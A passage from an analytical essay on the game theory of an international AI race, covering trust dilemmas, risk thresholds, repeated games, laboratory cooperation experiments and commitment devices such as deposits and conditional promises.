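With these numbers the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 5% risk the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state gains 0.5 by racing against a restrained rival. At 12% it is a trust dilemma. If its rival restrains, a state gets 0 by restraining and −0.2 by racing. If its rival races, the state still does better by racing (−1.08 instead of −1.96).

The crossover depends only on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. People who argue for racing often stress how terrible it would be to come second, but the loser's payoff does not appear in the formula because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of coming second.

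Greater risk can also turn a Deadlock into a dilemma, as it did when Catalini and colleagues' security formula included a shared danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which each round was a Deadlock (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6), but reckless play built up a risk of losing everything at the end. Once that risk could exceed about 13%, two careful players could expect to earn more over the whole race than two reckless ones.

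### How sure each side must be

Above the crossover, a state should restrain only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing earns pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is better when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what a state loses by restraining when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains. At 12% risk these losses are 0.88 and 0.2, so restraint is the better choice only if the state is at least 81% sure that its rival will restrain too. At 20% risk the losses are 0.8 and 1, and the threshold falls to about 44%.

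Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing. At 12% risk, a state that is 70% sure its rival will show restraint should still race. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to race too, even if it had not intended to. A state that has no idea what its rival will do, and so assumes even odds, should race whenever the risk is below about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, the states are in a trust dilemma, but neither will hold back without some positive reason to trust the other.

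Katzke and Futerman recognise this critical level of confidence but make it sound easier to reach than it is. They argue that it falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. With their illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 (their table lists the column player's payoff first), a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will show restraint. But if T were 9, the state would need to be 50% sure, even though the gap between R and P would be the same. They also write that their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. A mild preference does make the game a trust dilemma, but it leaves the required confidence close to certainty. With the payoffs in the table above, for example, a state needs to be 90% sure when the risk is 11%.

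The fear of losing does not affect the crossover, but it greatly raises the confidence a state needs. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as human extinction. If the harm of losing is 9 instead of 1, the required confidence rises from 81% to 96% at 12% risk, and from 44% to 80% at 20% risk. The premise that ASI would bring total military dominance makes a race more dangerous, but it also makes trust harder to justify. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese ASI as equally disastrous whether or not China can control it, so it builds its own. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

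People have long disagreed about whether defeat is as bad as annihilation. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that it was worse. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. A government that agrees with Compton needs much less confidence in its rival.

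There is some direct evidence that AI developers see themselves in a trust dilemma, though it comes from statements that carried little risk for the speakers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. If he meant it, he would rather pause than race when his competitors pause, and that preference distinguishes a trust dilemma from a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would also prefer a general pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. His answer fits both games, since even in a Prisoner's Dilemma each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.

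In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both answers and then model what happens when firms doubt each other. Two firms develop a dangerous technology, and either can stop for good at any time. Each suspects that the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In their numerical example, a race would last one unit of time on average before disaster. Suppose a firm takes two units on average to discover that its rival has stopped. By their formulas, if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, there are equilibria in which both stop immediately and others in which both race until disaster. Above 17%, two rational firms may still race until disaster, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust rises. These percentages are low because the example assumes extreme danger.

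A rational rival may behave like the type that never stops if it thinks that the technology is safe, or that everyone else is about to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This does no harm in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent would have raced anyway, but in a trust dilemma it can destroy the chance of mutual restraint.

### When one side is ahead

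A lead can change what each side wants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards ASI. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (losing is worth nothing). The harm to each state from a catastrophe is C, which can be much greater than 1.

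The model has four kinds of outcome. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in any trust dilemma. In "Safe Harmony", the danger is so great that both states pause without needing reassurance. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

Two equal states go through the first three of these outcomes as C rises. If the winner's advantage is 1 and luck plays little part in who wins, both race until C reaches about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above that each does better to pause whatever the other does.

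Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader then pauses and the follower races when C is between about 1.35 and 3.6. At C = 2, racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader still prefers to pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of winning and would win safely. Its expected payoff is 0.51, compared with 0.45 if it also raced. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

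In this case the follower races whatever the leader does, so reassurance would not help, but a larger share of the benefits might. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower will join the pause once C passes 2.2, instead of 3.6.

The table shows which factors change the thresholds for two equal states. "Luck" is the model's σ (sigma), and the higher it is, the less speed and capability affect who wins.

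| Winner's advantage | Luck (σ) | Risk if a racer wins | Mutual pause is stable from C = | Pausing is always best from C = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

As in the RAND model, restraint is easier when winning matters less and when racing does less to improve a state's chances. A more reckless race has mixed effects because, by assumption, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed. Mutual pausing then becomes stable at a lower C, but a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose, so trust matters over a much wider range.

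Roussel and colleagues present these results as a case for a moratorium, but their "pause" is closer to careful development, because when both states pause, one still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. A real ban would be more tempting to break than this pause, as in the RAND model. If each state valued a world without ASI at 0.5, the same as its expected payoff from a mutual pause, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their model somebody always builds it.

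A leader can also have reason to slow down so that its rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. When the danger is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but constant racing by both firms is not.

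In one of their intermediate examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research while its rival catches up, and then both continue safely at that speed. But if the rival would keep racing after catching up, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. The leader would therefore race, even though both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research. Unlike the follower in Subversion, this rival would stop racing once it had caught up, provided it expected the other firm not to race either.

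### Why shared ruin may deter nobody

Some economists doubt that the size of a shared catastrophe affects the decision to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. The side that deploys expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The side that waits expects −200, so deploying is better by 70. If each side instead lost 10,000, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying would still be better by 70. As in the RAND model, the loss from the catastrophe cancels out.

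The same thing happens in the simple model with W, L and D, but only when the rival is racing. A state that holds back against a racing rival loses P − S, which equals (1 − q)(W + L)/2 and does not depend on D. Racing against a restrained rival lowers a state's payoff by R − T, which equals qD − (1 − q)W and grows with D. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will speed up by default. The result therefore explains why a race is hard to leave, but it does not show that two states would race if they could both hold back. D also does not cancel out if a second racer adds to the danger, which can turn the game into Chicken. Even firms that are already racing may be able to stop. In the model where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms stop in every equilibrium if the danger is high enough and each sees at once when the other has stopped.

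A harder objection is that a state may trust its own precautions more than its rival's, which gives it an extra reason to race. Tan calls this reason a "saviour premium", equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of causing one, as the state sees them. If the harm is 1,000, and a state thinks that its own AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance, the premium is 100. A worse catastrophe would give the state more reason to build AGI first.

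Such confidence can also turn a trust dilemma back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each state in the simple model believes the risk is 5% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. Each then expects a payoff of 0.5 if it races alone, and racing is the dominant choice for both. If the true risk is 20% whoever wins, each state's expected payoff when both race is −1.8.

If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. The winner may also have given up much of its caution to win, as Armstrong and colleagues found for leaders with narrow leads. Rendall and colleagues add that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. These are good reasons for a government to doubt its own confidence, but governments act on what they believe, so an overconfident one will still race.

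### Disagreement about the danger

In the RAND model, a race can follow when one country sees enough danger to want restraint and the other does not. In a trust dilemma, merely suspecting such a disagreement can cause a race. Suppose that two states both put the risk at 12%, so each needs to be 81% sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Neither knows the other's estimate. If one sees a 25% chance that its rival puts the risk at only 5%, and so will race regardless, it cannot be more than 75% sure of the rival's restraint. It should then race, even though both states see the same danger and would prefer mutual restraint. If both put the risk at 20%, each would need to be only 44% sure, and the same suspicion would not rule out restraint.

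Experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 10% crossover in this example. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI is often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Two governments could each consult respectable experts and reach different conclusions about which game they are in.

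Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They point to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and to the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. They also cite President Biden's order of October 2023, which required AI developers to share safety test results with the US government. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Declarations and opinion polls showing that more people are worried do not establish that any government thinks a catastrophe would outweigh the benefits of winning.

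Leaders may also understand a danger and accept it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". The United States ran that risk rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis is evidence that governments will risk ruin to avoid falling behind when a rival has already moved, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if the rival held back. It ended when each side agreed to remove missiles.

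Governments can disagree about the size of the risk, however, as long as each puts it above its own crossover and believes that the other does too. If both think that a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1%, and a government that puts the risk at 2% has the same basic preference as one that puts it at 20%. The first would need more trust, though. With L = 1, it would have to be about 49% sure that its rival would hold back, while the second would have to be only 4% sure.

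Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The 15% risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues is a judgement based on surveys, and they treat the harm from a catastrophe as known, although each government will judge it differently. Someone who expects ASI to end disease and poverty may value winning almost as highly as avoiding a catastrophe, and would then put the crossover near 50%. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a trust dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs and not on their exact size. That reasonably defends their claim about which game the states are in, but it doesn't support their optimism about how the game will end, because the confidence each side needs depends on the size of the payoffs.

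Katzke and Futerman also suggest that governments could build trust by showing each other that they are rational. But in a trust dilemma, a rational government races if it expects its rival to race, so each government also needs evidence that its rival sees the danger and intends to hold back. That evidence might come from costly signals, inspection or past behaviour.

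## The case that repeated dealings can sustain restraint

Past behaviour can reassure a rival only if the two sides deal with each other more than once, as most rivals do. Governments and companies repeatedly decide how fast to push a technology, and each can see some of what the other did before. A state that breaks an agreement this year may face a rival that races in every later year, and fear of that may be enough to make it keep the agreement. If so, restraint could last even when each round, taken alone, is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

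### A known last round

Suppose the two states in the original table (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) both know that they will choose exactly ten times. In round ten, there is no later round to affect, so they face a one-shot dilemma and both race. In round nine, both know that they will race in round ten whatever happens now, so restraint earns no later reward and both race again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. Each state ends up with a total of 10, instead of the 30 it would have received from ten rounds of mutual restraint. This reasoning, called backward induction, also applies to a hundred rounds, which is why Flood and Dresher's game had no equilibrium in which the players cooperated.

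Real players rarely follow backward induction all the way to defecting in the first round. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reviews ten-round experiments in which most people cooperated at first. Cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth. Nash had predicted something like this for Flood and Dresher's players, with cooperation under the threat of retaliation and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

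Reasoning backwards from the last round leads both players to race throughout only if each is certain that the other will reason the same way. Suppose A thinks B will either restrain itself until A races and then race for good, or race in all ten rounds. A could hold back until the last round, switching to racing earlier if B races first. Against the B that starts with restraint, this earns A 32 (nine rounds at 3 and one at 5), while racing throughout earns 14. Against the B that always races, it earns A 1 less than racing throughout, because A holds back in the first round. A therefore does better on average to start with restraint if it sees more than a 1 in 19 chance, about 5%, that B will do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that A may have reason to cooperate even if it is certain that B is rational, as long as B might think that A has doubts.

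Backward induction starts from a round that both states know would be the last, so it cannot begin if every round has some chance of being followed by another. Uncertainty about the exact end is not enough to prevent it. If both states know that the game cannot go beyond round 50, they can reason back from that round even if they expect the game to stop much sooner.

In a trust dilemma, restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so two states that trust each other can hold back to the end.

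### What retaliation can deter

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim trigger". Each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Whether this deters a breach depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), the weight a state gives to the next round's payoff. With δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now. This may be because the state is impatient or because there is a one-in-ten chance that no next round will come.

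Steady restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the original table this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If a breach were more tempting, with T at 9, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75.

This assumes that the victim sees the breach at once and responds in the next round. Suppose instead that the cheater can race for k rounds before retaliation begins. It then collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes

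δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At δ = 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is six rounds, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Averaged over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less, cheating earns 2.87 per round with a six-round delay and 3.09 with a seven-round delay, compared with 3 from restraint. More patient states, with δ = 0.95, could tolerate a delay of 13 rounds. A state can do little to make its rival more patient, but it may be able to find out sooner what the rival is doing.

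Permanent retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, which gets 1 per round instead of 3. The threat is credible in the sense that neither state gains by returning to restraint alone. But both would gain by agreeing to start again, so a state that expects its rival to agree has less reason to fear retaliation if it cheats.

Even very patient states may never reach mutual restraint. Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, since a state gains nothing by holding back against a rival that always races. The folk theorem, a standard result, shows that there are also equilibria in which patient players cooperate in any given fraction of the rounds, from none to all.

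Repetition thus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a trust dilemma. At δ = 0.9, a state that restrains until its rival races gets a total of 30 against a rival that does the same and 9 against one that always races. A state that always races gets 14 against the first kind of rival and 10 against the second. By the formula for trust dilemmas, a state should start with restraint if it is more than 6% sure that its rival will too. As δ falls, the required confidence rises to 20% at δ = 0.75, 50% at δ = 0.6 and 100% at δ = 0.5, so two states that only just meet the condition for deterrence need almost complete trust.

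### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the rival's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s, when he invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat got the highest score. Axelrod gave these results to the 63 entrants in a second tournament, but tit-for-tat won again.

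Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives a rival that returns to cooperation, and its behaviour is easy to predict. The first property seems to have helped a great deal, since the eight programs that had it took the top eight places in his original tournament.

Later work has made tit-for-tat look less special. No program is best against every set of opponents. For example, a program does best by always defecting if its opponents ignore its moves. New tournaments in 2004 and 2005 marked twenty years since Axelrod's book. In the one closest to his original, tit-for-tat came 14th out of 50. The winner played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent and then switched to whatever worked best against it.

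Tit-for-tat also requires more patient players than permanent retaliation does. A cheater can race once, accept one round of punishment and then return to mutual restraint. In the original table, it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is profitable if δ is below two thirds.

A more serious weakness is that tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. An intelligence agency might mistake a permitted experiment for a forbidden one. If both states play tit-for-tat and one wrongly thinks the other has raced, it races in response. The other retaliates, and they take turns racing until another mistake breaks the pattern. That mistake may restore restraint, or it may leave both racing. In a long enough game, even a tiny rate of error reduces each state's average payoff to 2.25, the same as if both chose at random. Permanent retaliation does worse still, because the first mistake ends restraint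 for good.

States can limit the damage by forgiving some breaches. Suppose a state forgives a breach with probability g. A rival that cheats once gains 2 immediately, but if the state retaliates, the rival loses 3 in the next round because it gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − g), so the rival gains overall by cheating if g is more than one third. A formula by Per Molander (1985) gives the same limit for these payoffs, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which prints the formula, gives the result as 25%. The calculation above and Molander's formula both ignore discounting. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the later loss counts for less and the limit falls to about 26%.

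Another approach, tit-for-two-tats, is to retaliate only after two breaches in a row. It beat tit-for-tat in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of changing at random. But forgiveness helps only while mistakes are fairly rare. If a rival's observed moves are almost unrelated to its intentions, retaliation cannot influence the rival, and constant racing is the best reply.

### A breakthrough that ends the game

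The threat of retaliation works only if the cheated state gets another turn, and it might not get one in a race to AGI. A state that cheats and wins could gain so much that its rival can no longer punish it, so the threat would fail when cheating is most tempting. On this view, a race with a single finishing line is closer to a one-round game than to a repeated one.

Abraham and colleagues address this objection in a second model. In each round, two countries choose restraint or racing, and there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive that round. If AGI arrives, they get the payoffs of the one-shot model and the game ends. Otherwise, each collects an interim payoff from that round's progress, and they choose again.

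Retaliation can still deter cheating, as the case without interim payoffs shows. With the earlier numbers (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1), racing alone earns 6.6, mutual restraint 6 and mutual racing 5. Suppose each country will answer a breach by racing in every later round. A cheater then expects 6.6 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and 5 if it arrives later. Cheating beats restraint only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the response. This is the earlier condition with p in place of δ, since (6.6 − 6)/(6.6 − 5) is 0.375, or 1 − 0.625.

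A slow response weakens deterrence here too. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, retaliation still deters a breach when it begins after nine rounds. If the chance is 30%, retaliation must begin within two rounds, so countries have less time to respond as AGI gets closer. If each country fixed its pace at the start and never reacted to the other, both would race even with repeated rounds, as they do in the one-shot game.

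The interim payoffs can strengthen restraint or destroy it. In a round without AGI, each country gets C if both restrain and D if both race, while a country that races alone gets F. (The fourth payoff, E, goes to a country that restrains alone, and it drops out of the calculation.) Permanent retaliation then sustains restraint when

c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the loss from a breach, which brings the danger c and replaces C with D over the p/(1 − p) rounds the countries can expect before AGI arrives. The right side is the gain from a breach, which is a better chance of being first if AGI arrives immediately, and otherwise one round of F instead of D.

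At p = 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds before AGI. Suppose a racing country earns the same interim payoff whether or not its rival races, so that F = D. Restraint then survives only if each country earns at most about 0.09 more per round when both race than when both hold back. That amount is less than 1% of the winner's prize of 10, but over nine rounds it cancels the benefit of avoiding the danger.

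When AGI is likely to be far off, therefore, much depends on whether restraint or racing yields the higher payoff in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible in this case as long as C is greater than D. C could be greater if racing wastes money or causes costly accidents, but this is less likely for companies that depend on selling their newest systems. When AGI is very close, the interim payoffs hardly matter, and the condition for cooperation approaches that of the one-shot game, in which c must exceed 1.6.

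Two of the model's assumptions also make cheating less attractive than it might be. First, a country that races alone for a round loses its head start once its rival responds, because each then has an even chance of being first again. Second, racing affects who gets AGI but not how soon it arrives. Cheating would be worthwhile in more cases if it left a lasting lead or brought AGI forward.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p may change as knowledge accumulates. This could damage an agreement more than they suggest. Suppose that both countries, still with c = 1 and no interim payoffs, can foresee a year in which the chance of AGI arriving will rise above 62.5% and stay there. Retaliation will no longer deter cheating then, so both will race. Restraint in the year before will earn no later reward, so both will race that year too, and the agreement unravels back to the present, just as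 it does with a known last round.

For this to happen, each country would have to know the year, know that the other knew it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds assumptions of this kind implausible even for a shopkeeper and a customer, and AGI forecasts are much vaguer than a shopkeeper's plans. Still, a government that merely suspects the last round is near has less reason to keep an agreement. The problem goes away if c = 2, because the one-shot game is then a trust dilemma and restraint can survive to the end.

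### Repeated games in the laboratory

Theory can show when restraint is possible, but not whether people will achieve it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether they do, using 266 students at New York University. After each round, a computer continued the game with a fixed probability of either a half or three quarters. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points. Defecting alone earned 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating alone 12. Each point was worth $0.006. The students changed partners after every game and played between 23 and 77 games each.

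In the table, the third column is the discount factor needed for permanent retaliation to deter a breach. The fourth column is how sure a player must be that their partner is cooperative before cooperation is the better choice. The last column is the share of players who cooperated in the first round, across all their games.

| Chance of another round | Reward (R) | Discount factor needed | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round |
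|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 0.72 | cannot be enough | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 50% | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 75% | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 75% | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 75% | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

In the first row, where retaliation cannot deter a breach, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the early games to under 6% in the later ones. Where retaliation can deter a breach, cooperation still fell from 31% to 22% as players gained experience if it required more than 50% confidence, but rose from 47% to 71% if it required less. The confidence a player needed therefore predicted behaviour better than the discount factor alone, as we would expect if the repeated game is a kind of trust dilemma. Players were also more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating.

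The prospect of further rounds can increase cooperation even when the average number of rounds stays the same. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games that lasted equally long on average, and found that players cooperated more when the end was random. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and also found that cooperation was more likely where an equilibrium could support it.

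Players in these games always knew what their partners had chosen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), removed that certainty for most of their 384 participants at Harvard. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In the main versions, each move had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version.

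When the benefit was 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. In those versions, about two thirds of players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. When the researchers removed the random errors from the most rewarding version, only 42% did. Many players said afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an accident. Few players used tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies were to retaliate only after two or three defections.

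Errors did not always reduce cooperation. In the most rewarding version, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in sixteen went wrong and 59% when one in eight did. Forgiving players can apparently keep cooperating despite a moderate number of mistakes. But between 14% and 23% of players in the three more rewarding versions defected constantly, although cooperative strategies earned more. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the study, in 2016.

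Speed of response had the largest effect. Friedman and Oprea paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60 seconds at a time. In one version, the students could switch freely between cooperation and defection and saw their partner's choice immediately. The median pair cooperated 89% of the time. That figure fell to 25% when the researchers divided the minute into eight rounds, and to zero when they allowed only one choice.

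They then varied the number of rounds, using payoffs of T = 18, R = 10, P = 4 and S = 0. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds, but with sixty it approached the level seen in continuous play. The students knew exactly when each minute would end, so backward induction should have ruled out cooperation in every version. Yet cooperation in continuous play usually lasted until the final few seconds.

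Friedman and Oprea explain this by how quickly players responded to a defection, which left little to gain from defecting first. The median response took 0.62 seconds. A player who defected early would enjoy the temptation payoff for less than a second and might then lose the reward for the rest of the minute. A player who waited too long to defect also lost little, because they could respond just as quickly. If players will accept such small losses, cooperation need not unravel.

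The evidence on promises is thinner. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that Gary Charness found in 2000 that players in a trust dilemma reached the better outcome when one of them could send a message beforehand. A promise means more in a trust dilemma than in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who convinces the other to cooperate then has reason to cooperate too. Dal Bó and Fréchette also mention a 2007 experiment in which players of a Prisoner's Dilemma often cooperated, but those players could also transfer money to each other. Since repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of trust dilemma, exchanging promises might help patient rivals settle on restraint, but Charness's experiment did not test this.

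### From students to states and companies

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate. The players were students who risked a few dollars, knew every payoff and made their own decisions. A government may not know its rival's payoffs or even its own, and its ministries, generals and companies argue over what it should do. The direction of the results is more likely to apply to governments, because a longer future, a larger reward for restraint and a quicker response to cheating all make cheating less worthwhile for them too.

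Practice is a harder problem, because students learned over dozens of games and the theory predicted their behaviour poorly in the first. With a reward of 40, for example, 54% of Dal Bó and Fréchette's students began their first game by cooperating when the chance of another round was a half, but only 37% did when it was three quarters. With experience, students began by cooperating more often when the chance was three quarters. Rival states have long records of dealing with each other, including some reciprocal arms reductions, but they have no chance to practise a race to AGI.

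A breach in the laboratory is also easy to undo. When Friedman and Oprea's players broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, they and their partners eventually resumed it in 85% of cases, having lost almost nothing. But a company that breaks an agreement and discovers a better way to train its systems keeps that knowledge, so its rivals may doubt that returning to the old terms would restore the old balance.

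Airlines provide some evidence from outside experiments, though governments try to prevent the kind of restraint they showed. A computerised system introduced in the early 1990s let American airlines change fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier to keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. The stakes were far larger than in any experiment, and quick responses seem to have had the same effect. But a lower fare attracts customers only if they can see it, which means rivals can see it too, whereas an AI laboratory can work on a more powerful system for months before it has to show anyone anything.

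## What makes a promise of restraint credible

The threat of retaliation does little to stop a laboratory that can finish its work before anyone notices. People who doubt that repeated dealings are enough want rivals to bind themselves in advance, so that breaking a promise would be impossible or would do them more harm than good. But what they promise also matters, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma a state can make a credible promise and be worse off for it.

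### Promising to match a rival

Suppose state A irrevocably commits itself to restraint, whatever B does. In the original table (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), B then gets 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. So B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by racing too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) gives the general result that no unconditional promise by one side leads to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

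Now suppose A commits to matching B, restraining if B restrains and racing if B races. B gets 3 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it restrains, and both get 3. One such conditional commitment solves the dilemma, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, and B doesn't have to promise anything.

A can do this only if it sees B's choice before making its own. Schelling notes that when players move in turn, the second player must be able to make the promise. If both must choose at the same time, each has to bind itself on condition that the other does too.

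A's threat to race if B races is credible without any binding, because A would get 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A's promise to restrain if B restrains is harder to believe, because A could get 5 by racing instead. In Chicken, where P is −1, the threat is also hard to believe, because A would do better to restrain than to race against a racing rival.

The table shows B's best reply when A binds itself, and what A then gets, using the earlier payoffs for each game.

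| Game | A binds itself to restrain | A binds itself to match B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | B races, A gets 0 | B restrains, A gets 3 |
| Trust dilemma | B restrains, A gets 3 | B restrains, A gets 3 |
| Chicken | B races, A gets 0 | B restrains, A gets 3 |
| Deadlock | B races, A gets 0 | B races, A gets 1 |

Renouncing a technology unilaterally makes sense for a government in a trust dilemma but is a serious mistake in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that doesn't know which game it is in is safer promising to match the other side's choice, because that does at least as well as unilateral renunciation in every case.

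### Deposits and hostages

A large enough penalty makes such a promise believable, but only if somebody is likely to detect a breach. Suppose each state leaves a deposit, D, with a third party, who keeps the money after finding that the state has raced. If a breach comes to light with probability d, racing costs dD on average. Restraint is then the better choice against a restrained rival if

dD > T − R,

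and against a racing rival if

dD > P − S.

In the original table, the right-hand sides are 2 and 1, so the average loss must exceed 2. With an even chance of detection, the deposit must be more than 4. A deposit of 5 would reduce the payoff from racing alone to 2.5 and the payoff from mutual racing to −1.5, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did. If the chance of detection were only 10%, the deposit would have to exceed 20, which is four times the original payoff from racing alone.

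A deposit that satisfies only one condition can still help. In the simple model of a race with a 5% risk of catastrophe, T − R was 0.5 and P − S was 0.95. If racing led a state to lose an average of 0.7 from its deposit, the Prisoner's Dilemma would become a trust dilemma, in which each state does better by showing restraint if its rival does, but by racing if its rival races. The states would then need reassurance as well as the deposit.

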